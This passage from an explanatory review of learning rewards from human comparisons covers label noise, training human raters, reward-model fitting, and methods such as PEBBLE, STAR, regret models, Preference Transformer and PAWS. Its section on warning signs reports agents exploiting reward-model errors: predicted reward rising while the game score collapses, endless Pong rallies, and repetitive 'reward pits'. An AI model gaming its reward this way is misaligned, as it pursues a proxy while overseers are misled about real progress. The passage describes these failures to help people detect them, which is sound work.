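| Humanoid standing up | PEBBLE's | −20% | −21% | −35% |
| | Robust | +10% | −12% | −21% |

With only five training runs behind each score, small differences mean little. The humanoid's improvement at 10% is probably chance.

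The robust method keeps a set of candidate reward functions and narrows it down after every ten answers. If it discarded every candidate that contradicted an answer, one false answer would eliminate the correct reward function. It therefore allows each candidate a few contradictions, for example three in ten. In the main experiments, Xie and colleagues set this allowance to the true error rate, which nobody would know in practice. Setting it too high did little harm in one test (30% when the true rate was 20%), but allowing no contradictions hurt performance badly.

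People's errors are also less evenly spread than random flips. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) made errors depend on the behaviour being compared, for instance on how similar the two trajectories were. In most of these settings, a leading noise-robust method did worse than a method with no protection against noise. A method built to tolerate evenly spread errors may therefore handle people's errors poorly.

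Comparisons collected from real people can be a very poor guide to a benchmark's reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) examined human comparisons for a simulated hand that manipulates a pen. In two datasets, the answers contradicted the benchmark's reward 60% and 55% of the time. The paper describes this as noise, but random guesses would contradict the reward only about half the time. Unless the datasets are very small, the participants were probably judging something other than what the benchmark rewards, in which case collecting more answers of the same kind wouldn't help.

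Using an AI model instead of people doesn't eliminate wrong labels. According to *TREND* (2025), up to 40% of the labels from a vision-language model, which judges images and text, can be wrong. At that rate, even a perfect learning method would need more than 30 times as many labels as it would if they were reliable. *TREND* adds a few expert demonstrations to make up for the bad labels.

### Can people learn to answer as the algorithm expects?

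An honest, careful answer can still lead the algorithm to learn the wrong reward if the person doesn't judge the clips the way the algorithm assumes. The usual algorithm assumes that people prefer the clip that contains more reward, but people may also consider whether the agent is making good decisions. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' game, a van loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination. A van that collects three coins while driving away from the destination breaks even, while a van that drives three squares towards it loses 3 points. The algorithm assumes that people prefer the first clip, but they may prefer the second because the van is driving in the right direction.

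The researchers tested whether they could move people towards either way of judging. The second, the regret model, measures how far each decision falls short of the best available one. All participants learned the game's rewards first, so the experiments tested how people apply rewards they already know. Each person then compared about 50 pairs of clips, typically three moves long. The table shows how often their answers matched each way of judging, first in the untreated group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

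| What the researchers changed | People per group | Match with reward in the clip | Match with quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant score beside each clip | 39–43 | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Taught people the rule | 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Taught the rule, then switched to a new game | 10 | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Reworded the question only | 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

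Displaying the scores worked well, but it requires knowing the reward function that the comparisons are supposed to reveal. Teaching people to calculate the relevant score is possible in practice. Participants practised on 18 pairs and got feedback on 12 of them. The final question also named the score they should use, so the effect reflects both the training and the wording of the question. The session took about twice as long as one without training.

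When the game changed, people taught to judge clips by the reward in them still did so, but people taught to judge by the quality of decisions did not follow that rule any more closely. The second rule was harder, and people who had learned it reported more trouble concentrating, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue was a cause. This group may also have had less room to improve, because even untrained people judged mostly by the quality of decisions.

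Rewording the question is easy, but it had mixed results. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" raised the match between people's answers and the reward in the clip by ten points. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" made no clear difference. A fifth experiment, with ten people per group, added tunnels that sent the van to a random place. Neither the decision-making question nor a new one, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", significantly moved answers towards its intended rule. The researchers had meant the new question to draw attention to how good the van's prospects were at the end of the clip, but it moved people towards judging decisions.

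These effects are less certain than they look because the main significance tests treat every answer as independent. In most of the experiments, each group's roughly 500 answers came from only nine or ten people.

A closer match also didn't always produce a better reward. The researchers trained reward functions on the answers and checked whether the resulting policies were nearly optimal. Rewording the question helped with both rules in the game without tunnels, and teaching the rule about decisions helped too. But when people learned the rule about reward in the clip and stayed in the same game, the learned rewards were worse than those from untrained people, despite the 22-point improvement in the match. The researchers attribute this to a known weakness of the rule. If two clips are equally long, adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change which clip has more reward,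 but it can change whether the van should finish or keep driving.

People also agreed with that rule less often than with the rule about decisions. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), those who had learned it gave it 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for the other rule.

### Demonstrations and reasons

Untrained people can give demonstrations as well as comparisons. In DemPref, Palan and colleagues' method, a person first steers the robot through the task. The program uses this demonstration to narrow down the possible weights in a reward made of hand-coded features, then refines them with comparisons. In simulation, one demonstration and 10 comparisons worked as well as 30 comparisons alone for a driving task, 35 for Lunar Lander and 20 for a reaching robot arm.

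A planning program that knew the true reward produced those demonstrations, and people's demonstrations are clumsier. Even in simulation, three demonstrations worked less well than one for the robot arm task, where good demonstrations are harder to produce. Errors in a demonstration can lead the learning program to the wrong weights, and it then needs more comparisons to correct them.

Palan and colleagues also had 15 people, six of them with experience in robotics, train a physical arm to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. Each person used two systems, one with a single demonstration and 15 comparisons, the other with five demonstrations and no comparisons. Participants significantly preferred the first system and the robot it produced, but didn't find it easier to use. Many had struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard. The robots trained only on demonstrations often didn't reach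 for the target, because they had learned to avoid the obstacle too strongly. The study shows that comparisons can repair poor demonstrations, but not that real people's demonstrations reduce the number of comparisons needed, since nobody trained the arm with comparisons alone.

People can also explain their choices. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two mushrooms they would rather pick, which features mattered, and which mushroom was better on each feature. If a person mentions only colour, the method treats the other features as irrelevant to the choice. It then swaps those features between the two mushrooms and keeps the same answer, which creates new training examples without further questions. With four irrelevant features, one answer can produce 15 extra pairs. The method needed fewer comparisons than one based only on which mushroom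 people preferred, and the extra questions didn't significantly increase people's effort. *Freeform Preference Learning* applies a related idea to robot manipulation, collecting separate labels for qualities that people name.

However, picking a mushroom is a single decision, so Peng and colleagues' experiments didn't require working out which of many steps mattered. Their method also needs a list of features and a reward that adds up a separate score for each feature. And people may leave out a feature because they can't see it, like the force in the arm-scratching videos. The program would then swap the forces between the clips and record that the person's preference stayed the same.

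## Fitting a reward to the comparisons and training on it

A program has to turn people's answers, whatever their form, into a reward for every step the agent takes. Most methods build on the loop that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, which trains the reward model and the policy at the same time.

### The training loop

The loop has five steps:

1. The agent acts, and the program stores its trajectories.
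2. The program cuts short clips from the trajectories and chooses pairs of them.
3. A person picks the better clip in each pair, or answers "tie" or "can't tell".
4. The program refits the reward model to the answers collected so far.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the new model's rewards, and the agent acts again.

These steps run in parallel, so the agent keeps training while people answer. But this means its reward keeps changing, which makes some learning algorithms work poorly. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy directly from recent experience. Other researchers had already used these successfully with changing rewards. On the simulated robots, they also gave the agent a small bonus for varying its actions, to keep it exploring.

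The first clips have to come from an untrained agent. The researchers used such clips for a quarter of all comparisons on the robots and for the first 500 on each Atari game. On Atari, they trained the reward model on these 500 before the policy began to learn, because an agent that follows an untrained reward model can settle into bad behaviour and never recover. After that, they collected comparisons less often. On the robots, the rate fell to half its starting value after 2 million steps and to a third after 4 million. The exact schedule may not matter much, since *B-Pref* found little difference on most tasks between decreasing, constant and increasing rates with the same total number of comparisons.

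### From answers to a reward

The reward model is a neural network that takes in a situation (and sometimes an action) and outputs a number. To predict a person's choice between clips A and B, the program adds up these numbers over each clip. Call the totals R_A and R_B. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that the person prefers A:

P(A) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Suppose clip A shows the robot laying the fork and has a predicted total of 3.0, while clip B shows it nudging the plate and has a total of 2.0. Then P(A) = 20.09 / (20.09 + 7.39) = 0.731. Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 103 and 102 would give the same probability. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

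According to this formula, people almost never make mistakes when one clip is much better. To allow for random errors, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Half of those random answers favour A:

0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.708

The program then measures how badly the model predicted the actual answer, using the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −(y_A ln P(A) + y_B ln P(B))

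If the person chose A, y_A is 1 and y_B is 0. For a tie, both are 0.5. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.708 = 0.345 if the person chose A and −ln 0.292 = 1.23 if the person chose B. Training adjusts the network to minimize the sum of these losses over all the answers.

The 10% allowance matters most when a person contradicts a confident prediction. If A's total is 10 points higher and the person presses the key for B by mistake, the loss without the allowance is about 10, as much as 29 answers like the one above, and the network would change a lot to fit that one mistake. With the allowance, the loss is about 3.

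People choose between clips and never score individual steps. When a person chooses clip A, training pushes up the predicted reward of every step in A equally hard, whether or not that step affected the choice. The network can tell useful steps from useless ones only because similar steps appear in other clips, some of which people rejected.

Adding up rewards within a clip also means that events before the clip shouldn't count. The instructions accordingly told contractors to pick the clip in which "better things happen", to judge only what they saw, and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. A robot that starts a clip with three items already in place therefore gets no credit for them.

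### What the comparisons leave open

Many different rewards fit the same answers equally well. If nobody makes a mistake, doubling every reward leaves every choice unchanged. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that comparisons can show which clip is better but not the scale of the underlying reward. In the Bradley–Terry model, however, scaling up the rewards makes the predictions more confident, so the scale of the learned reward partly reflects how consistently people answered, which isn't the same as how much they cared.

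However, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, describe deep reinforcement learning as very sensitive to the scale of the reward. Every 100,000 steps, they shifted and rescaled the learned reward so that it had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 over the clips people had judged. Christiano and colleagues used the same standard deviation on Atari, and a standard deviation of 1 on the robot tasks.

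Shifting the mean is harmless only if every episode has the same length. Otherwise, as in the van game, adding a constant at every step can change whether the agent should finish or keep going. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the ends of episodes or hiding them from the agent, but they did so because an ending can reveal information about the task that no person supplied, such as when an episode ends whenever the robot falls.

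### Several reward models instead of one

With only a few hundred answers, a neural network can fit the data in many ways. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on its own random sample of the answers. The samples were drawn with replacement, so some answers appeared more than once and others not at all. The program normalised each model's output separately and averaged the three to get the agent's reward. It also held out about 37% of the answers for each model as a check. If a model predicted these much worse than its training answers, the program restrained the network's weights more strongly.

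The ensemble also helps to choose questions. The program draws ten times as many pairs as it needs, has each model predict the person's choice, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions differ most. If the three models put the probability of choosing clip A at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, at least two of them are wrong, and the person's answer will correct at least one. If all three put it at 0.5, the clips are probably about equally good and the answer will change the models little. Some methods use a single model and pick the pairs closest to 0.5, but they can't distinguish between these cases because one model could predict 0.5 in either.

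The evidence for choosing pairs this way is mixed. It made performance worse on some of Christiano and colleagues' own tasks. Ibarz and colleagues dropped it because it did no better than random choice on Atari and slowed their reward model's updates. In *B-Pref*, it helped a four-legged robot, as did picking the pairs closest to 0.5. The results may differ because the most disputed pairs often show odd behaviour that a good agent would never produce, so labelling them doesn't help the agent.

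### Which parts of the method matter

Christiano and colleagues removed one part of their method at a time and retrained the agents. A program with access to the true reward answered the questions, 700 for each robot task and about 5,500 for each Atari game. They averaged the results over five runs per robot task and, with few exceptions, three per game.

The most revealing change was to collect every label at the start of training. In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, some of the resulting agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. They kept up extremely long rallies, repeating the same sequence of shots. According to the researchers, the agent visits different situations as it improves, so a reward model trained only on early clips captures just part of the true reward. Early clips of Pong presumably show many lost points and few won ones.

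Long tasks should suffer more from this than Pong does. At a 30% success rate per subtask, the table-setting robot reaches the glass in fewer than 3% of its attempts. Almost none of the early clips would show a glass, so the reward model's output for handling one would be little more than a guess. The people comparing clips therefore have to stay available while the agent is still reaching new stages of the task.

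Single frames also worked much worse than clips on the robot tasks, and would have needed significantly more comparisons to match the results from clips. In another test, the program supplied the true total reward of each clip instead of comparing two clips. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better than these totals. The researchers think this is because the reward's scale varied too much for the network to predict the totals well. On Atari, where they had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of label was consistently better.

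### Fewer labels through exploration and stored experience

Christiano and colleagues estimated in 2017 that 5,000 labels took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while a day of computing for the same Atari agent cost about $25, so labels were not obviously the main expense. The cost of labels matters more when a task needs tens of thousands of them, or when only a few people know the task well enough to provide them.

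*PEBBLE* (2021) changed the loop in two ways. First, it added an exploration phase, in which the agent seeks out new situations before people compare any clips. By then the robot may at least have knocked into the plate and picked up a fork, so people don't have to start by comparing clips of an untrained robot twitching.

Ibarz and colleagues had solved the same problem with human demonstrations. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two Atari games that require a lot of exploration, their agents made no progress when trained on comparisons alone. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Exploration before labelling needs no demonstrator, but it doesn't show the robot which new situations lead towards a finished table.

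PEBBLE's second change was to reuse old experience. The policy-gradient algorithms in the original loop learn from recent experience and then discard it. Other algorithms, such as SAC, store past steps and learn from them many times, so they need far fewer steps in the environment. But each stored reward comes from the reward model in use at the time and soon becomes outdated. PEBBLE therefore recalculates every stored reward whenever the reward model changes, which takes computing time but no new labels or experience.

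With 1,400 labels from a program, PEBBLE performed as well on simulated walking tasks as SAC trained on the true reward. On Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, it used between 2,500 and 50,000 labels. PEBBLE's own developers trained it in the demonstrations of new behaviors, so those demonstrations provide little evidence about non-experts. *B-Pref* later compared PEBBLE with an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method, giving both the exploration phase and the same way of choosing pairs. PEBBLE still did better on most tasks, especially with the robot arm, which suggests that reusing experience accounts for much of its advantage.

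### STAR and overconfident models

With very few labels, the reward model becomes too confident about the clips it has seen, and the agent then overestimates how much reward it can get. These two errors reinforce each other. *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds a correction for each to PEBBLE's loop.

The first error comes from the loss function. If a person prefers clip A to clip B, the loss keeps falling as A's total reward rises further above B's. With a hundred labels, the network can widen these gaps by memorising details of individual clips. Christiano and colleagues' 10% allowance limits the damage from a wrong answer, but the loss still falls as the gap grows. STAR treats each answer as 95% certain, so the loss for a pair is smallest when the totals differ by ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and rises if the gap gets any larger.

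The same adjustment barely helped in *B-Pref* when the teachers gave wrong answers. STAR's simulated teacher made no errors, and the adjustment addressed a shortage of labels instead. Consistent with this, the best adjustment was larger for tasks with few labels than for tasks with many.

The second error comes from the agent's value estimates, its predictions of the return after each action. SAC and similar algorithms improve these estimates by assuming that the agent will choose well at the next step. If ten actions are all worth 5 points but the estimates range from 4 to 6, the agent picks the action with an estimate of 6. The overestimate then feeds into the estimates for earlier steps. Errors in the reward model make this worse, because the agent seeks out actions with mistakenly high rewards. STAR trains a second, more cautious estimate that uses only actions the agent has tried, and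 it penalises the policy for straying too far from the actions this estimate rates highest. On a simulated running task, STAR's value estimates were 7% too high, compared with 25% for MRN, the best earlier method in the study.

The two corrections contribute separately, as Bai and colleagues found by removing them:

| Version | Cheetah Run, score (100 labels) | Window Open, success (100 labels) | Sweep Into, success (4,000 labels) |
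|---|---|---|---|
| Full STAR | 714 | 65% | 81% |
| Without the limit on the gap | 609 | 50% | 60% |
| Without the cautious estimate | 580 | 41% | 51% |
| Without either | 492 | 10% | 42% |

### What STAR's percentages measure

Bai and colleagues report that STAR performs 34.8% better than earlier methods online, where the agent gathers new experience as it learns. This figure compares STAR with MRN on three walking or running tasks and three robot arm tasks. On average, STAR reached 94.1% of the score of SAC trained on the true reward, and MRN reached 69.8%. Most of the gain came from the robot arm tasks, where STAR matched SAC and MRN reached 61%. On the walking and running tasks, STAR reached 88% and MRN reached 78%. A program answered every preference question correctly, and each task had five training runs.

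The other reported gain, 29.7%, is for offline learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything new. Bai and colleagues describe it as an improvement over "state-of-the-art methods" without saying which one. The scores suggest an answer:

| Offline tasks | STAR | DTR | IPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking through a maze | 58.7 | 55.9 | 16.7 |
| Walking and hopping | 91.5 | 88.7 | 79.1 |
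| Robot arm | 77.0 | 74.3 | 79.3 |
| Average of the three groups | 75.7 | 72.9 | 58.4 |

STAR's average is 29.7% higher than that of IPL, a method that learns from preferences without a separate reward model, but only about 4% higher than that of DTR, the strongest competitor overall. IPL beat STAR on the robot arm, so nearly all of the 29.7% comes from IPL's very poor results in the mazes.

The offline labels at least came from people, who compared between 100 and 1,000 pairs of three-second clips per task. However, they had experience with robotic tasks, so they may not count as non-experts. The maze result is relevant to long tasks because the true reward there is sparse. STAR scored almost the same as IQL (58.8), a standard offline algorithm that learned from the true reward.

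Bai and colleagues also trained four new behaviours with 50 human answers each. One was a backflip by a one-legged robot, for which Christiano and colleagues had used 900 answers. Neither group measured how good the backflips were, so the eighteenfold reduction in answers is only a rough estimate.

### Planning for informative experience

PEBBLE and STAR choose questions from whatever the agent has done. UBP2, Nabail and colleagues' method, has the agent seek out behaviour worth asking about. The agent learns to predict what will happen after each action, simulates several possible futures, and picks one with high predicted reward or high uncertainty. UBP2 uses the same two criteria to choose which pairs of clips to ask about. Once the labels run out, the agent switches to an ordinary learned policy.

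On ten Meta-World tasks, UBP2's success rate averaged 76.1% over the whole of training, compared with 61.6% for MRN. This average includes the early stages, so it reflects how quickly a method learns as well as how good its final policy is. When Nabail and colleagues replaced UBP2's way of choosing pairs with a standard one, the average fell to 69.3%, so about half of the gain came from choosing better pairs. They didn't compare UBP2 with STAR. A program again supplied the labels.

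Another approach uses a model to label the easy pairs, so that fewer need a more reliable source. In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026), a vision-language model, which relates images to text, labels most of the pairs, and a person or other reliable source labels selected ones. Those labels also improve the model, so fewer pairs need outside labels over time.

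### Signs that training is going wrong

The clearest warning that an agent is exploiting errors in its reward model is that the predicted reward rises while people's opinion of the behaviour doesn't. Ibarz and colleagues produced this effect deliberately by freezing the reward models from their most successful runs on nine Atari games and training new agents on them from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was trained alongside them, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward climbed while the game score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour that the reward model wrongly scored highly.

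When labelling continued during training, Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary drops of this kind, especially when some labels were wrong. Labellers can penalise a loophole in new comparisons once the agent uses it often enough to appear in the clips. This makes loopholes harder to correct in long tasks, where one at the last stage may appear in very few clips.

Tasks outside games have no score to compare with the predicted reward, so somebody has to keep checking the agent's behaviour. One way is to show people a recent clip next to an older one from the same stage of the task. The current reward model should score both clips, because normalisation makes scores from different points in training hard to compare. If the model scores the recent clips much higher but people pick them only half the time, the agent is probably exploiting an error in the reward model. Accurate predictions on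 held-out comparisons don't rule this out, because a reward model can make them and still train a bad policy.

People can also look for errors before the agent finds them. The method in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) generates artificial behaviour with the highest possible predicted reward and asks people to judge it. In a simple navigation task, other methods learned to reward continuing up and to the right, past the goal. The artificial examples exposed such mistakes, and the final reward model rarely rated a neutral or unsafe position as good.

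Growing disagreement within the ensemble is another warning. If the models agreed about last week's clips but disagree about today's, the agent has probably reached situations that the comparisons don't cover, and it needs new labels there. Agreement is less informative because all of the models learn from the same people. If a misleading viewpoint fools every rater, the models will all make the same mistake.

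Repetitive behaviour can also be a sign of a faulty reward, as the endless rallies in Pong were. Ibarz and colleagues found that well-meant human answers can cause it. Their contractors preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The researchers had hoped these preferences would help in games that need exploration, but the preferences created "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless movements. The same problem could occur at the table if a person always prefers the clip in which the gripper moves towards the glass. The robot would reach for the glass, draw back and reach again, and each short clip of reaching would look like progress. Repetition is normal in walking, but a table-setting robot should rarely need to approach the same glass twenty times, so counting its approaches would reveal the problem.

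## Assigning credit across a long task

A longer clip would show if a robot keeps reaching for a glass and drawing back, but it would also make it harder to tell which of the robot's steps the person liked or disliked.

### What one answer leaves open

Suppose a person watches two complete attempts at setting a table, each 1,000 steps long, and prefers the first because the robot knocks over a glass at step 940 of the second. Each answer gives at most one bit, and singling out one step among 1,000 takes about ten bits, so even perfectly chosen questions would need about ten answers to locate the mistake. Ordinary comparisons need many more because two attempts differ in hundreds of small ways. Until the mistake is located, the reward model also predicts lower reward for the 939 steps before it.

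Shorter clips reduce the ambiguity about which steps deserve credit, but they don't remove it. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual method fits the reward model to totals over whole clips, while the agent learns from the model's output for single steps. If a five-step clip has a total of 5, each step could be worth 1 point, or the third step could be worth 5 and the others nothing. Both versions predict the same preferences but reward different behaviour. When each attempt gets only one overall preference, the model may put most of the reward on a few isolated steps. Ready-made skills, such as grasping and placing, leave fewer decisions to credit, but someone has to supply them.

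### What a short clip leaves out

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, the car escapes with a scrape. Only the second clip contains a penalty, so the usual formula favours the first, although most people would probably choose the second.

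Knox and colleagues call the assumption behind this formula the partial-return model. Their alternative, the regret model, is the rule about the quality of decisions that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught in the van game. When actions have predictable results, a clip's regret is

regret = V(start) − (reward in the clip + V(end))

Here V is the highest return an agent could still collect from a given situation. Suppose a robot is 10 steps from its goal and each step gives a reward of −1, so V(start) is −10. In clip A the robot takes three steps towards the goal, and in clip B it takes three steps away.

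| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the goal at the end | 7 | 13 |
| Reward in the clip | −3 | −3 |
| V(end) | −7 | −13 |
| Regret | −10 − (−3 − 7) = 0 | −10 − (−3 − 13) = 6 |

The rewards in the clips are equal, so the partial-return model gives each clip a 50% chance of being the person's choice. The regret model applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the regrets and gives clip A a chance of 1/(1 + e⁻⁶) = 99.8%.

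A program that assumes partial return can still fit a preference for clip A by learning a reward for moving towards the goal. This reward is dense, so it may even help the agent. But the person's actual reward was −1 per step wherever the robot went, and a learned reward for approaching things can also produce the endless reaching described above.

When outcomes depend partly on chance, regret compares the expected result of each action with that of the best action, so luck doesn't affect it. Under partial return, buying a lottery ticket looks like a good decision whenever the ticket wins.

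### What unlimited answers could reveal

Knox and colleagues also proved that the regret model can recover the right behaviour from an unlimited number of answers. If people answer according to regret, with or without random errors, and the data cover every possible pair of clips of a given length, the best-fitting reward has the same optimal policies as the true one. The proof relies on a clip having zero regret if all its actions are optimal and positive regret otherwise. The answers therefore show which clips tie for best, and so which actions are optimal in each situation.

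The partial-return model offers no such guarantee, even if people follow it perfectly. Suppose an agent can choose a safe option worth 0 or a gamble that loses 10 points half the time and wins otherwise. A person who never makes mistakes ranks winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing, whether a win is worth 9 points or 11. But the gamble has an expected value of −0.5 if a win is worth 9 and +0.5 if it is worth 11, so the best action differs even though the preferences are the same. Random errors would help here, because people make more of them when two outcomes are close in value.

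Comparisons of equally long clips leave a constant in the reward undetermined, as in the van game, and errors don't help determine it. Comparing single steps under the partial-return model also leaves the discount factor unknown, and on a long task this factor largely determines whether a distant goal is worth pursuing.

### Which model fits people better

Knox and colleagues tested whether people judge by regret, which these proofs don't show. They recruited people online, taught them the rewards in a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid, and collected 1,812 comparisons from the 50 who understood the task. They measured how well each model predicted the answers, using the cross-entropy loss that is used to train reward models. The regret model predicted better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the partial-return model and 0.69 for guessing. But neither model predicted individual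 answers well, since these losses mean that they typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of about 57% and 54%, respectively.

With between about 18 and 90 answers, rewards learned under the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often than those learned under the partial-return model. With about 180 or more, rewards from both models always did. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the partial-return model's results, and without that batch its policies did worse than moving at random.

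Regret takes a lot of computation because it depends on the best possible return, and finding that return means solving the task again each time the reward changes. Knox and colleagues avoided this by estimating the best return from a set of policies they prepared in advance, which is practical on a small grid.

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, raise the more basic objection that people can't judge by regret if they don't know what the best behaviour is. Their model instead assumes that people add the reward in the clip to the reward they expect if the agent carries on as it is. For the robot that always drops a glass it holds by the rim, the grip causes little or no regret if a better robot could set the glass down safely from that position. Their model still counts the likely fall against the clip. The person has to predict only what the robot on the screen will do, which is easier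 than knowing the best behaviour but still hard from a two-second clip.

### Giving some moments more weight

In all these models, every step in a clip counts equally. Kim, Park and colleagues argue in *Preference Transformer* (2023) that people respond strongly to remarkable moments and that earlier events change how they see later ones. Their reward model is a transformer, the kind of network used in language models. It reads a whole clip and gives each step a reward and a weight. The reward can depend on everything in the clip up to that point, and the weight depends on the entire clip. The weights add up to 1, and the weighted sum of the rewards goes into the Bradley–Terry formula.

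Suppose a five-step clip has rewards of 1, 1, −5, 1 and 1, where the −5 is for a falling glass. With equal weights, the clip scores −0.2. If the fall has a weight of 0.6 and the other steps 0.1 each, the clip scores −2.6, so the model can fit a strong dislike of the clip without lowering the reward for the four good steps.

Letting the reward depend on history also makes new behaviours possible. Kim and colleagues used 300 answers to train a one-legged robot to do a double backflip. An ordinary reward model failed to teach this because the robot's position at one instant doesn't show how many times it has turned. A reward that depends on history could also distinguish a robot putting down the fork for the first time from one putting it down for the tenth. But the model's memory covers only one clip. And when the agent trains, the program uses the rewards without the weights, so the weights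 help assign credit only while the program is fitting the answers.

Kim and colleagues compared the learned rewards with each task's own reward, using fixed recordings and the same learning algorithm. The table shows scores averaged over eight runs per task. For the robot arm, the scores are success rates.

| Tasks | Task's own reward | Ordinary reward model | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
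| Four mazes | 58.8 | 20.2 | 49.4 |
| Four hopping and walking tasks | 84.4 | 62.4 | 83.7 |
| Four robot arm tasks | 78.6 | 72.8 | 74.7 |

The mazes require the longest sequences of correct decisions, and they show both the largest improvement over the ordinary model and the largest remaining gap from the task's own reward. In the hardest maze, Preference Transformer scored 19.6, compared with 44.4 for the task's own reward.

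The researchers answered all the questions themselves, between 100 and 1,000 per task, because they expected crowd workers' answers to be noisy. The results therefore provide little evidence about non-experts. But they give a reason to be cautious about simulated labels, because a program that answered by adding up the benchmark's reward often disagreed with the researchers. In the mazes, the program did not account for which way the robot was heading.

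### Training on whole clips

Taranovic and colleagues avoid relying on estimates for single steps, which they accept are unreliable. Their method, PAWS, learns from a fixed set of recordings. It fits a network to the answers in much the usual way, but treats the network's outputs as advantages, which measure how good an action is relative to the alternatives. A clip's regret is the sum of its actions' shortfalls, so PAWS can apply the regret model without solving the task first.

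The program then adds up the advantages in each recorded clip to get a total, A, and trains the policy to imitate the clips. Each clip has the weight

weight = exp(A/λ)

With λ = 1, clips with totals of 3, 2 and 0 have weights of about 20, 7.4 and 1. A smaller λ concentrates the imitation on fewer clips. On the robot arm tasks, the program set λ so that training effectively used 10% of the clips. Every action in a clip has the same weight, so the program doesn't need to identify which actions led to the preference.

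Taranovic and colleagues compared weighting whole 64-step clips with weighting single steps. They trained policies on ten Meta-World tasks, using the same two network designs for both methods.

| What the program weights | Success with 50 answers | Success with 500 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole clips | 51–52% | 78% |
| Single steps | 40–44% | 63–67% |

With 50 answers, imitating all the recordings, good and bad, succeeded 46% of the time, so the single-step estimates did worse than using no preferences. Preference Transformer reached 50% and 74%. In another test, the researchers kept a network trained on 64-step clips and shortened only the clips used to update the policy. Success fell from 78% to 76% with 32 steps, 70% with 16 and 64% with 8.

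But the recordings suited this method. They came from four policies ranging from poor to expert, so most clips were probably about equally good or bad throughout. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that weighting single steps would probably work better if the quality varied within a clip. Quality could easily vary this way on a long task. If the robot lays the fork neatly and then knocks over the glass, PAWS has to imitate both actions or neither.

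A program supplied the labels in these tests, based on how likely the best recorded policy was to take each action. Ten people from outside the research team also compared 50 pairs of clips for each of two tasks. PAWS opened a door in 82–86% of attempts, compared with 77% for Preference Transformer. On a button-pressing task, the figures were 56–57% and 55%, a difference that could be due to chance.

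PAWS didn't match training on the tasks' own rewards. The best SAC policies that supplied its recordings succeeded in 95% of attempts on average across the ten tasks. The comparison is uneven because the SAC policies were trained for up to 910,000 steps of practice, while PAWS had only recordings. On four walking and running tasks, one version of PAWS with 500 answers earned between 58% and 94% of the best recorded policy's return.

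### What happens as episodes get longer

Assmus and colleagues varied the length of the episodes. Their method, SP3O, has no reward model. It collects 50 answers on which clip in each pair is better and uses the split to estimate how much better it is. If 40 answers favour clip A, the estimated difference is ln(40/10) = 1.39. SP3O then makes the actions in the better clip more likely and those in the worse clip less likely, in proportion to this difference.

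The researchers compared SP3O, using clips of 5, 20 and 50 steps, with three methods that also have no reward model but compare whole trajectories. Each method updated its policy 100 times, with 10 new trajectories per update, and the researchers repeated this 100 times for each episode length. The table shows how the average reward per step changed as episodes grew longer.

| Simulated robot | SP3O | Online DPO | P3O | ZPG |
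|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged "ant" | Rose | Rose | Steady | Fell |
| Two-legged "half-cheetah" | Steady | Fell | Steady | Fell |
| Swimmer | Rose | Fell | Fell | Fell |

At the longest horizon, SP3O did best on every robot with at least one of its three clip lengths. The pattern also appeared when Assmus and colleagues trained a language model to write less toxic text. As the passages grew from 64 to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), comparing sentences reduced toxicity sooner, while comparing whole passages took longer.

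The robot experiments used a simulated judge and limited SP3O, Online DPO and P3O to the same total number of compared steps, which allows SP3O far more answers. With 1,000-step episodes, 45 pairs of trajectories contain as many steps as 2,250 pairs of 20-step clips. At 50 answers per pair of trajectories, SP3O would need more than 11 million answers over a full run, compared with 225,000 for each of the other two methods. Only a program could supply that many, and Assmus and colleagues suggest using SP3O where feedback is easy to obtain.

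The simulated judge also knew what happened after each clip, because its score included rewards from the rest of the trajectory. A person would have to guess. Assmus and colleagues' analysis shows how much such guesses matter. If L is the clip length, N is the total number of steps watched, and ν is the largest error in the judge's estimate of the future, the error in estimating a policy's value has two parts:

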